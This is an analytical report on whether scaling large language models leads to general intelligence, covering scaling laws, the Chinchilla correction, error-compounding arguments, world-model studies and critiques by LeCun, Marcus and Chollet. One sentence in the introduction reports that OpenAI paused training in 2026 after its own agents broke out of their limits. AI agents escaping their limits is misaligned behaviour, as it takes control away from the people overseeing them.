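# Is Scaling Large Language Models the Right Path to General Intelligence, and Did Rival Labs Learn That It Is Not from OpenAI's Setbacks?

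## How scaling works, and why other labs copied OpenAI (2019 to 2023)

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict the next piece of a text and then to answer, reason and act. The best-known LLM products are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Scaling an LLM means training it with more adjustable numbers, more text and more computing power. Since 2020 most leading AI companies have bet that scaling leads towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, but definitions differ, and some disagreements about AGI are only about how to define it.

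This report asks whether scaling large language models is the right path to general intelligence, and whether rival labs concluded that it is not by watching the setbacks of OpenAI, which bet on scaling first and most publicly. The two answers could differ, because a rival could give up on a method that works, or keep using one that will fail because customers pay for it. OpenAI's setbacks also differ in kind, and rivals would learn different things from a model that is too weak than from one that is too hard to control. Its Orion model disappointed before it came out as GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 met a cool reception. In 2026, the company paused training after its own agents broke out of their limits.

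### What the critics claim, and what a rival could have learned

The strong claim against LLMs is that they cannot lead to AGI at any scale, whatever their developers add in training. When challenged, most critics defend a weaker claim. Some hold that pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) is not enough. Others expect AGI to combine LLMs with other kinds of components. A few accept that scaling LLMs would lead to AGI but doubt that anyone can afford to scale them far enough.

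People easily shift from one of these positions to another. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is perhaps the most famous opponent of LLMs. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview by the AI news site Transformer, quotes him as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." The word "just" makes this one of the weaker claims. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and scales LLMs as hard as anyone, told an interviewer that there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. The two men's views on whether scale alone is enough are therefore closer than their reputations suggest. The distinction between the claims also affects how to interpret evidence. If a model improves greatly through further training after pretraining, that supports the claim that pretraining was not enough, but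 it counts against the strong claim.

A rival that watched OpenAI stumble could likewise have drawn any of four lessons:

- leave LLMs and build some other kind of system;
- keep LLMs and scale something other than pretraining, such as training by trial and reward, or the computing power a model spends while it works on a question;
- do pretraining better than OpenAI did it;
- slow down.

Only the first of these implies that LLMs are the wrong path. Doing pretraining better implies nearly the opposite, since a company that blames OpenAI's execution still trusts the method. A rival may also do any of these things for reasons unrelated to OpenAI.

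### Pretraining, loss and compute

Developers first split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network has a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, it processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the parameters so that the network would have given the actual next token a higher probability. Repeating this over hundreds of billions of tokens produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but follows instructions poorly.

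Post-training covers everything after pretraining. Developers train the model to imitate good answers, and they also use reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward. In the early years, people supplied the rewards by marking the answers they liked. Later, developers increasingly used tasks whose answers a program could check, such as code and mathematics. According to Transformer, most of the knowledge in these models still comes from pretraining.

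Loss is the score that pretraining reduces, and a lower loss means better predictions. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69, and if it gave a probability of one hundredth, the loss is 4.6.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to calculate corrections to the parameters. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute C is therefore roughly 6 × N × D. On a fixed budget, doubling the size of a model halves the amount of text it can be trained on.

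The belief behind this heavy spending is older than the LLM boom. In *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019), the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods using computation win by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who build in human knowledge, he wrote, get an early advantage and then lose it. Sutton was arguing for computation and general methods, and LLMs are one way to use them. People often cite the essay as a case for LLMs in particular, which goes further than he did. His former student David Silver, who led reinforcement-learning research at DeepMind for over a decade, left to build systems that learn from their own experience, with no human text.

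### The first scaling laws

In January 2020 a group at OpenAI published measurements that turned the attitude into something a finance department could use. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the network design that Google researchers had introduced in 2017 and that nearly all LLMs use. Their models ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, drawn from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. When nothing else held the model back, the loss followed a power law in each quantity:

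L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

N_c, D_c and C_c are constants that depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how quickly the loss falls. Under a power law, every doubling multiplies the loss by the same factor: 0.95 for parameters, about 0.94 for data and about 0.97 for compute. Each doubling reduces the loss only slightly, but Kaplan and colleagues found that the trend held across more than six orders of magnitude, with no sign of bending at the top end. They noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. The shape of the network hardly mattered. Changing its ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

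This meant that a company could estimate the result of a very expensive training run from a series of cheap ones, and that spending more improved models more reliably than clever design did. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27, so most of any new budget should go into a bigger model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces GPT-3 to this advice. GPT-3 followed within months of the scaling paper and had 175 billion parameters, up from 1.5 billion in GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model.

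### Chinchilla

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), from the rival London laboratory DeepMind, which Google owned, showed that this advice was wrong. The researchers trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split of a compute budget in three ways. First, they varied the length of training for models of fixed size. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and found the model size with the lowest loss for each. Third, they fitted one formula to all the final losses. Their three estimates of the exponent relating the best model size to compute were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 from Kaplan's group. These estimates implied that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, with around 20 tokens per parameter.

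Nobody was training that way:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
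| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the theory by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the even larger Megatron-Turing model on most of the tasks they tried.

Their formula is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the floor. Text is partly unpredictable, and even a perfect predictor would pay this much per token. The term with N is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the term with D is the penalty for a finite amount of training. With Gopher's figures the size penalty is 0.05 and the data penalty 0.25, so DeepMind had spent heavily on shrinking a term that was already small.

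Now take Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The size penalty is 0.0835 and the data penalty 0.1632, and

L = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.94.

Give it ten times the compute and split the increase evenly, as the theory recommends, so that parameters and tokens each grow by the square root of ten, about 3.16. That makes 221 billion parameters and 4.43 trillion tokens. The penalties shrink to 0.0564 and 0.1182, and

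L = 1.69 + 0.0564 + 0.1182 ≈ 1.86.

So ten times the computing power lowers the total loss by less than 4%, but it lowers the part above the floor, which is the only part any model can remove, by 29%. Halving that part takes about 90 times the computing power. The complaint that scaling works but costs too much rests on this undisputed arithmetic.

### The dispute over the constants

The published constants given above are slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI did not have DeepMind's data, so for *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) they recovered 240 usable data points from a chart in DeepMind's paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The published formula fitted those points badly. It also implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with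 20, the figure its other two methods gave.

DeepMind's researchers confirmed that one cause was their fitting program, which had averaged errors where it should have summed them, and stopped too early. The other cause was rounding. DeepMind's paper gives β as 0.28, but the fit had produced 0.2849, a small difference that matters when a trillion is raised to that power. The early stopping also explained an implausibly narrow confidence interval, of about 0.001, on the exponent for model size. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeats the check with a more exact reading of the chart and finds an interval more than forty times wider, centred on 0.50, as DeepMind's main finding requires.

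Here is the worked example under each set of constants:

| Constants | Floor E | Loss, Chinchilla | Loss, ten times the compute | Part above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.86 | 0.25, then 0.17 |
| The same fit, unrounded | 1.69 | 1.92 | 1.85 | 0.23, then 0.16 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.92 | 0.16, then 0.10 |

The advice to scale model size and data together still holds, but the corrected constants change the estimate of the best possible score, and therefore of how much room for improvement remains. By the new estimate, Chinchilla was already within 0.16 of the best possible score on this kind of text in 2022.

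Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute the Kaplan group's error to how it counted parameters. The group left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers that the network can process. These are a negligible share of a large model's parameters but can be half of a tiny model's, and Kaplan's models were mostly tiny. When Pearce and Song applied the Chinchilla formula using Kaplan's counting method and model sizes, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the old result and removed it by correcting three things: the compute counted for the last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and settings that had not been tuned separately for each model size.

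Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute the error almost entirely to tuning. In their experiments, the method of counting made little difference. They saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. The explanations do not fully agree, but all of them attribute the error to small models behaving differently from large ones.

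*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes its own data well but predicts worse the further one moves beyond the compute of the models used to fit it. This should concern anyone who forecasts giant training runs from small ones. In *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of training runs, fitted the formula in the standard way, and then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the resulting curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

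A disappointing large model is therefore weak evidence by itself that scaling has stopped working. The developer may have relied on an optimistic curve when several curves fit the results of the small runs. For the same reason, a smooth curve through the results of past models doesn't guarantee that the next model will follow it.

### From loss to ability

No customer buys loss. Does a fall from 1.94 to 1.86 make a model noticeably more capable?

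The typical probability that the model gives to the correct token rises only slightly, from 14.4% to 15.5%. But these gains multiply over a text, so the better model gives the true continuation of a thousand tokens a probability about 10^31 times higher. The weaker model already predicted easy tokens, such as commas and the ends of common phrases, almost perfectly. Much of what is left to improve is in tokens that depend on a fact, a sum or an inference. These are scarce in ordinary text, so a real improvement on them barely changes the average.

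DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla give a rough idea of how lower loss translates into better test scores. The printed formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla scored 67.6%, more than forecasters had expected any model to reach by June 2023. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

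Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to how researchers score the tasks, an argument reviewed in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). If a task counts as solved only when ten tokens in a row are right, raising accuracy per token from 80% to 90% to 95% raises the share of solved tasks from 11% to 35% to 60%, so gradual improvement looks sudden. Scoring explains some of the jumps, but apparently not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes tasks on which models of any size do no better than guessing until their loss drops below a threshold, even when the scoring is continuous. A fall of 0.07 in the loss therefore produces a new skill if a threshold lies just below the current loss, but if the threshold is much lower, the same spending produces nothing that a user would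 notice. The loss curve does not show where the thresholds are.

How closely ability follows loss depends on what else differs between the models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plots ability against loss, and models of different sizes and training set-ups all fall on a single line. Lourie and colleagues build their 2026 method on the principle that equal loss means equal ability, but this applies only to models that learned from the same data. DeepMind's formula gives GPT-3 a loss of 2.00 based on its size and token count, almost the same as Gopher's, yet GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU and Gopher scored 60.0%. The formula does not strictly apply to GPT-3, because OpenAI trained it on different text, and the 16-point gap suggests how much that text, along with everything else that differed, can matter.

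Post-training further weakens the link between pretraining loss and ability. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares small models after further training on reasoning problems. Those with lower pretraining loss usually did better, but in several cases they did worse. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance followed a clean trend with pretraining loss in only 39% of cases. The scaling laws are therefore good evidence that spending lowers loss, but much weaker evidence about which abilities will arrive, or when, and claims about AGI are claims about abilities.

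### How the others came to the same method

Rivals copied OpenAI in two waves. The first began with GPT-3 in 2020 and took place mostly among researchers. GPT-3 could attempt a new task after reading a few examples in its instructions, with no retraining, so a single large model looked as if it could replace many small specialised ones. As the table of models above shows, three of the four developers who trained the other giant models used roughly 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 had, and put the rest of their budgets into size. Hoffmann and colleagues say that the field was following Kaplan's paper and GPT-3's set-up, and their own laboratory had done so with Gopher. Pearce and Song later wrote that developers used vast amounts of compute inefficiently as a result.

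Chinchilla is the first clear case of a rival learning from an OpenAI mistake. DeepMind had copied OpenAI's recipe, noticed that it was faulty, and concluded that it should do pretraining better, not that language models were a mistake.

The second wave of copying was commercial. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success with the public brought scaling to the attention of chief executives. Google had the most to lose, and it seemed well placed to compete because its researchers had invented the transformer and it had already trained LaMDA to hold conversations. But DeepMind, one of Google's two AI laboratories, had made its name with reinforcement-learning agents such as AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, and OpenAI had worked out how to scale transformers and sell the result. According to the publication Transformer, Google's two laboratories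 "scrambled to pivot and catch up". Google announced the chatbot Bard in February 2023, merged the laboratories in April and released the first Gemini models in December.

In 2022, Meta trained a near copy of GPT-3, with the same 175 billion parameters. Its LLaMA models of February 2023 followed DeepMind's correction. The largest had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, almost exactly Chinchilla's proportions. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later fallen out with it, announced xAI in July 2023, and the company had its own LLM, Grok, by November.

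Copying OpenAI shows that these companies expected LLMs to be useful and feared being without one. It shows much less about whether they thought LLMs would lead to AGI. Google had a search business to defend, and it would have needed a chatbot in 2023 even if all its researchers had thought language models were a dead end. Likewise, when a rival later changed course, that was only limited evidence that it had decided LLMs would not lead to AGI.

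Anthropic's founders, by contrast, had no need to copy OpenAI, because several of them had measured the scaling curves themselves. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, four of the ten co-authors on the 2020 scaling paper, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with other former colleagues. If Anthropic has kept scaling LLMs, it is acting on a belief its founders held before they started the company, and OpenAI's later setbacks would have had to overturn that belief.

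### Chollet's complaint

By 2024 the convergence had a prominent critic inside Google, François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular software library for neural networks. He was launching a prize for progress on ARC, his own benchmark of visual puzzles. He designed ARC to test whether a system can learn new skills efficiently, which is how he defines intelligence, rather than recall old ones. In June he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". He thought LLMs were a dead end as a route to AGI, however useful they might become. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* explains Chollet's argument that money poured into LLMs at the expense of other approaches, leaving the real path to AGI unexplored.

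The complaint has some merit. Several of the best-funded laboratories followed a faulty exponent for two years because OpenAI had published it, which looks like herding. Early results on Chollet's own benchmark were also dismal. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and four years later, after an enormous increase in spending, GPT-4o scored 5%.

Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the same test in its most expensive configuration. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and said that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had built o3 by applying reinforcement learning to a language model so that it reasoned at length before answering. The result counts against both the strong claim and the complaint, because the company that had supposedly blocked progress made the advance, and did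 so by building on an LLM. It fits the weaker claim that pretraining alone was not enough.

The figure of five to ten years is hard to take literally, because defending it would require knowing what the same researchers would have discovered without ChatGPT. The years before ChatGPT offer little support for it. DeepMind had money, talent and a strong commitment to reinforcement learning throughout the 2010s, and it produced superb game-playing systems but not general intelligence. The boom also did not cut off funding for every alternative permanently. By 2026 investors had put over a billion dollars each into LeCun's new company and Silver's, though neither had a product to sell, and they probably would not have done so before ChatGPT. Chollet could fairly reply that money in 2026 does not make up for the years lost from 2020 to 2024. But Google and Meta chose to spend those years on language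 models after seeing GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not have forced them to.

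## Arguments that language models cannot reach general intelligence (2019 to 2025)

Chollet's complaint about lost years matters only if LLMs cannot lead to AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, LeCun and, from 2025, Sutton have also argued, for different reasons, that LLMs cannot or probably cannot do so.

### Errors that accumulate

An LLM writes one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers call such a model autoregressive. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, declared autoregressive LLMs "doomed". Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

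P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

Take e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, which is a page or two of text. The result is 0.99^1000 = 0.000043, or about one chance in 23,000. A smaller e changes the picture a great deal:

| Chance that a token goes wrong | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero | 69 tokens |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 tokens |
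| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 tokens |

LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller. But in Twitter posts reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he says this only mitigates the problem, because for any fixed e above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly fail.

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is over its assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and errors are never repaired. LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that independence was a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

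The result changes if a model can correct its errors. Suppose a model on the right track goes off it with probability e at each token, and a model off track recovers with probability r, for example by rereading a sum and correcting it. In the long run errors and recoveries balance, so the probability p of being on track satisfies e × p = r × (1 − p), which gives p = r / (r + e). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, p settles at about 91%, however long the answer grows. Miranda proposes testing an error model of this kind against LeCun's formula on real systems but reports no results yet.

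The formula is also not specific to LLMs. A mathematician writing a fifty-page proof risks an error at each step. Long proofs would hardly exist if nobody could repair mistakes, but mathematicians reread their work and correct it. The useful question is whether LLMs can do the same.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) offer a different reply in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context, and argue that these key tokens carry nearly all the risk of error. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, 90 key tokens with a 1% error rate would give a 40% chance of success. But if key tokens remain 9% of the text, an answer of 10,000 tokens has 900 of them and succeeds about once in 8,000 attempts, so the chance of success still falls exponentially, though more slowly. Avoiding exponential decay requires the number of key tokens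 to grow more slowly than the text, a hypothesis the paper does not fit to data.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, came closer to a direct test. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even for the best model in this experiment, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

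The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. LeCun's formula keeps e constant, so in this respect it was too favorable to LLMs.

Reasoning models, which like o3 write out their working before they answer, produced a different result. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha's group also measured how many additions a model could complete in a single reply at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four without written working, while its reasoning counterpart R1 completed over 100. Under LeCun's formula, GPT-5's figure would require about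 one error per 10,000 additions. The experiment does not show whether GPT-5 made that few errors or made more and corrected them.

Sinha and colleagues also use the formula to argue for scaling. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the task length at which it succeeds half the time is ln(0.5) / ln(p). Raising p from 99% to 99.9% is a small gain on a single-step test, but it increases that length from 69 steps to 693. So even with the slow fall in loss described earlier, the length of the tasks that models complete could grow rapidly.

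Language models remain weak at long tasks. *LEAD* (2026) reports that accuracy still drops quickly over long runs of simple steps, and treats dividing the task into parts as necessary for stability. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) derives mathematically that how much error accumulates depends on the task. The accumulated error has an upper bound where tokens depend mainly on their neighbours, as he assumes for code, and a lower bound where distant parts of a text depend on one another. A checker that occasionally intervenes limits the error, but his proof assumes that the checker is never wrong.

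If LeCun's argument about accumulating errors is right, LLMs ought to be worst at mathematics, where one bad step can ruin a proof. His 2024 slides listed maths among the things LLMs are bad at, but by February 2026 he was calling them strong in code, maths and law, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. Developers have to use computing power on intermediate steps and checks to contain error accumulation, but it does not set a ceiling on what LLMs can do.

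### A four-year-old's eyes

LeCun's second argument is that AI trained only on text can never reach human-level intelligence. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news report of November 2026, gives the figures from a recent interview. An LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens of roughly 3 bytes each, or about 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, which adds up to about 115 terabytes.

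Text: 20 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes

Vision: 16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun compares the text used to train a language model, up to 30 trillion tokens, with the visual data a small child has taken in, and rounds both to 100 terabytes. That much text is nearly all the public text on the internet. He concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training only on text. He used the same comparison in his February 2026 speech and again in Paris later that year, as The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports.

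LeCun has revised his comparison between the data a child sees and the data used to train an LLM. Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’* reports that in 2023 he calculated that a two-year-old had seen 30 times as much data as an LLM. In his Harvard lecture, a four-year-old had seen 50 times as much. By the end of 2024 the two amounts were about equal, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*, because he had cut his estimate of the flow through the optic nerves from 20 megabytes a second to 2 and the text used for training had grown about fivefold. His conclusion stayed the same even though the ratio fell from 50 to about 1, so the conclusion cannot have depended much on the ratio.

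Counting words gives a very different answer. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay published by Wellesley College's computer science department, calculates that a child hears at most 105 million words by the age of four, assuming 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day. By that measure, an LLM gets about 190,000 times as much language as the child. The comparison with a young child can therefore support the argument that LLMs get too little data or the argument that they need an absurd amount. LeCun made both points in his 2023 post, where he also praised people for getting smart with comparatively little training data.

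The number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so a child who stares at a wall for an hour receives gigabytes of mostly repeated data. LeCun replies that this redundancy is useful because a learner can discover regularities only in data that repeat them. That is reasonable, but it changes the argument from one about the amount of information to one about the kind. Children who are blind from birth also develop general intelligence, so people can develop it without the 115 terabytes of visual data, although blind children still learn about the physical world through touch, hearing and movement.

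The remaining argument is that people rarely write down how objects behave, because everyone already knows. This is a good reason to doubt systems trained only on text, but it applies less to the leading models, which developers also train on images and often on sound and video. LeCun answers that turning images into tokens and mixing them with text loses most of what matters, and his company is trying another design.

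### Does predicting tokens produce a model of the world?

A world model is a system that predicts how a situation will change, especially as a result of an action. LeCun said in February 2026 that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of actions. Two studies tested whether next-token prediction can produce a world model.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap, so whether a move is legal depends on the whole position. The model received only lists of moves, with no rules and no picture of the board. After training, the next move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization does not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the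 researchers left out all games that began with one particular opening move, nearly a quarter of all possible games.

The researchers then trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to predict from the first network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about a quarter when it used the activity of an untrained network. A probe might find information that the first network never uses, so the researchers also altered the internal activity until the probe's predictions matched a different board. The first network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even for positions that no real game could reach. The network had built a representation of the board and was using it to choose moves.

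Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, got a less encouraging result from taxi journeys in New York. They represented each journey as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. The models proposed legal turns nearly every time and almost always reached the destination, so by the usual tests they had learned the layout of Manhattan's streets.

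The researchers set two stricter tests. A model with a true map should allow the same continuations after any two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination ahead, and it should be able to tell apart routes that end at different intersections. The models often failed. The street map the researchers reconstructed to fit a model's output contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. Because of these faults, forcing detours at a rate of only 1% cut the share of successful journeys from nearly 100% to about 67%.

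The studies show that next-token prediction can produce a world model but does not guarantee one, and that good predictions are weak evidence that a model has one. Training data made a large difference. Models trained on random walks through the city coped with detours much better than models trained on efficient routes, and Vafa's group also found a more coherent model of Othello after training on random games than after training on championship games. Experts rarely reach the situations in which they would have to recover from a mistake. Vafa's group also used logic puzzles about seating arrangements to test existing LLMs, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Othello study covered only a tiny world with exact rules, so it does not refute LeCun's narrower claim about the physical world, but it does refute the general claim that a next-token predictor cannot represent the state of a world or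 how actions change it.

### Marcus and the edge of the training data

The taxi detours are an example of the failure that Marcus has warned about since before LLMs existed. He claims that neural networks generalise well to cases like those they were trained on and badly to cases outside that range, which researchers call "out of distribution". In an experiment he published in 1998, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which always end in 0. When he gave it an odd number such as 1111, it answered 1110. A person would see the rule "copy the input" at once, but the correct last digit had been 0 in every training example, so training had pushed that output towards 0 whatever the input.

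In March 2022 Marcus applied the idea to LLMs in the article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) repeats the article's two main points: predicting words is not the same as deep comprehension, and scaling laws are observations that may stop holding. Marcus also recalls who mocked him for the article, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and LeCun, who at that time rejected the idea of a wall.

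The obvious reply is to widen the training data until little lies outside it. The Decoder reports that Adam Brown, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave this kind of answer in a debate with LeCun, saying that current models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. Marcus responds that developers demonstrate reasoning models on maths and code because they can generate unlimited verified examples there, which they cannot do for the open-ended world. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) also claim that LLMs reason deeply only in fields like maths and coding, as part of their case for building small specialist models instead.

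Tests of social reasoning show a similar pattern. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) describes studies from 2024 in which GPT-4 models matched or beat people on most standard tests of working out what others believe. It also describes a study in which LLMs did substantially worse when researchers reworded the questions adversarially.

Execution errors can explain some apparent failures to generalise. In June 2025 Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models collapse on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles get large enough, and Marcus publicised the result widely. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. A solver that understands the puzzle perfectly but makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, would finish 8 discs in 77% of attempts, 10 discs in 36% and 12 discs in 2%. LeCun's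 formula therefore predicts the collapse from execution errors alone, without any limit on reasoning. Sinha and colleagues interpret the Apple result this way, noting that the models followed the correct plan for many steps before they failed.

Marcus's argument is also hard to test on commercial LLMs. Developers keep their training data secret, so a critic can attribute any failure to the problem being outside the data and any success to something similar being in it. His 1998 experiment was convincing because he set the limits of the training data in advance. The weakness he describes may also affect systems other than LLMs. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* that ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs, and some of the strongest of those programs learned by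 playing against themselves, without any text.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet would not be impressed by a model that had seen everything. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill and intelligence are different things. A developer who can supply unlimited training data, or build in unlimited knowledge, can buy any level of skill at a given task. In rough form, his definition of intelligence as efficient learning is:

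intelligence ≈ (skill gained × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

His full version averages this over many tasks. If two systems with the same prior knowledge reach the same standard of chess, one after ten million games and the other after a hundred, the second is far more intelligent. High exam scores are therefore weak evidence of an LLM's intelligence, because so much training went into them.

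LLMs do badly by Chollet's measure if their training text counts as experience. The best reply is that some of it might count as prior knowledge instead. The human brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and Chollet treats what it starts with, a modest set of basic ideas about objects, numbers and other agents, as prior knowledge. If pretraining plays a similar role, LLMs should be judged by how quickly the finished model learns something new, and GPT-3 could already attempt a task after seeing a few examples. However, Chollet's formula divides by both prior knowledge and experience, and pretraining gives an LLM vastly more specific knowledge than any baby is born with, so the reply only partly answers the objection.

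The definition also leaves open whether LLMs can reach AGI in the usual sense. An inefficient learner could reach AGI if developers can obtain enough training data for nearly all intellectual tasks. Chollet's argument supports the strong claim only if ordinary intellectual work constantly demands skills for which no such data exist. The argument also does not show that LLMs must remain inefficient. In 2024, o3 scored much higher than earlier models on his ARC benchmark, which suggests that further training can improve how LLMs handle unfamiliar problems.

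### Sutton and learning from consequences

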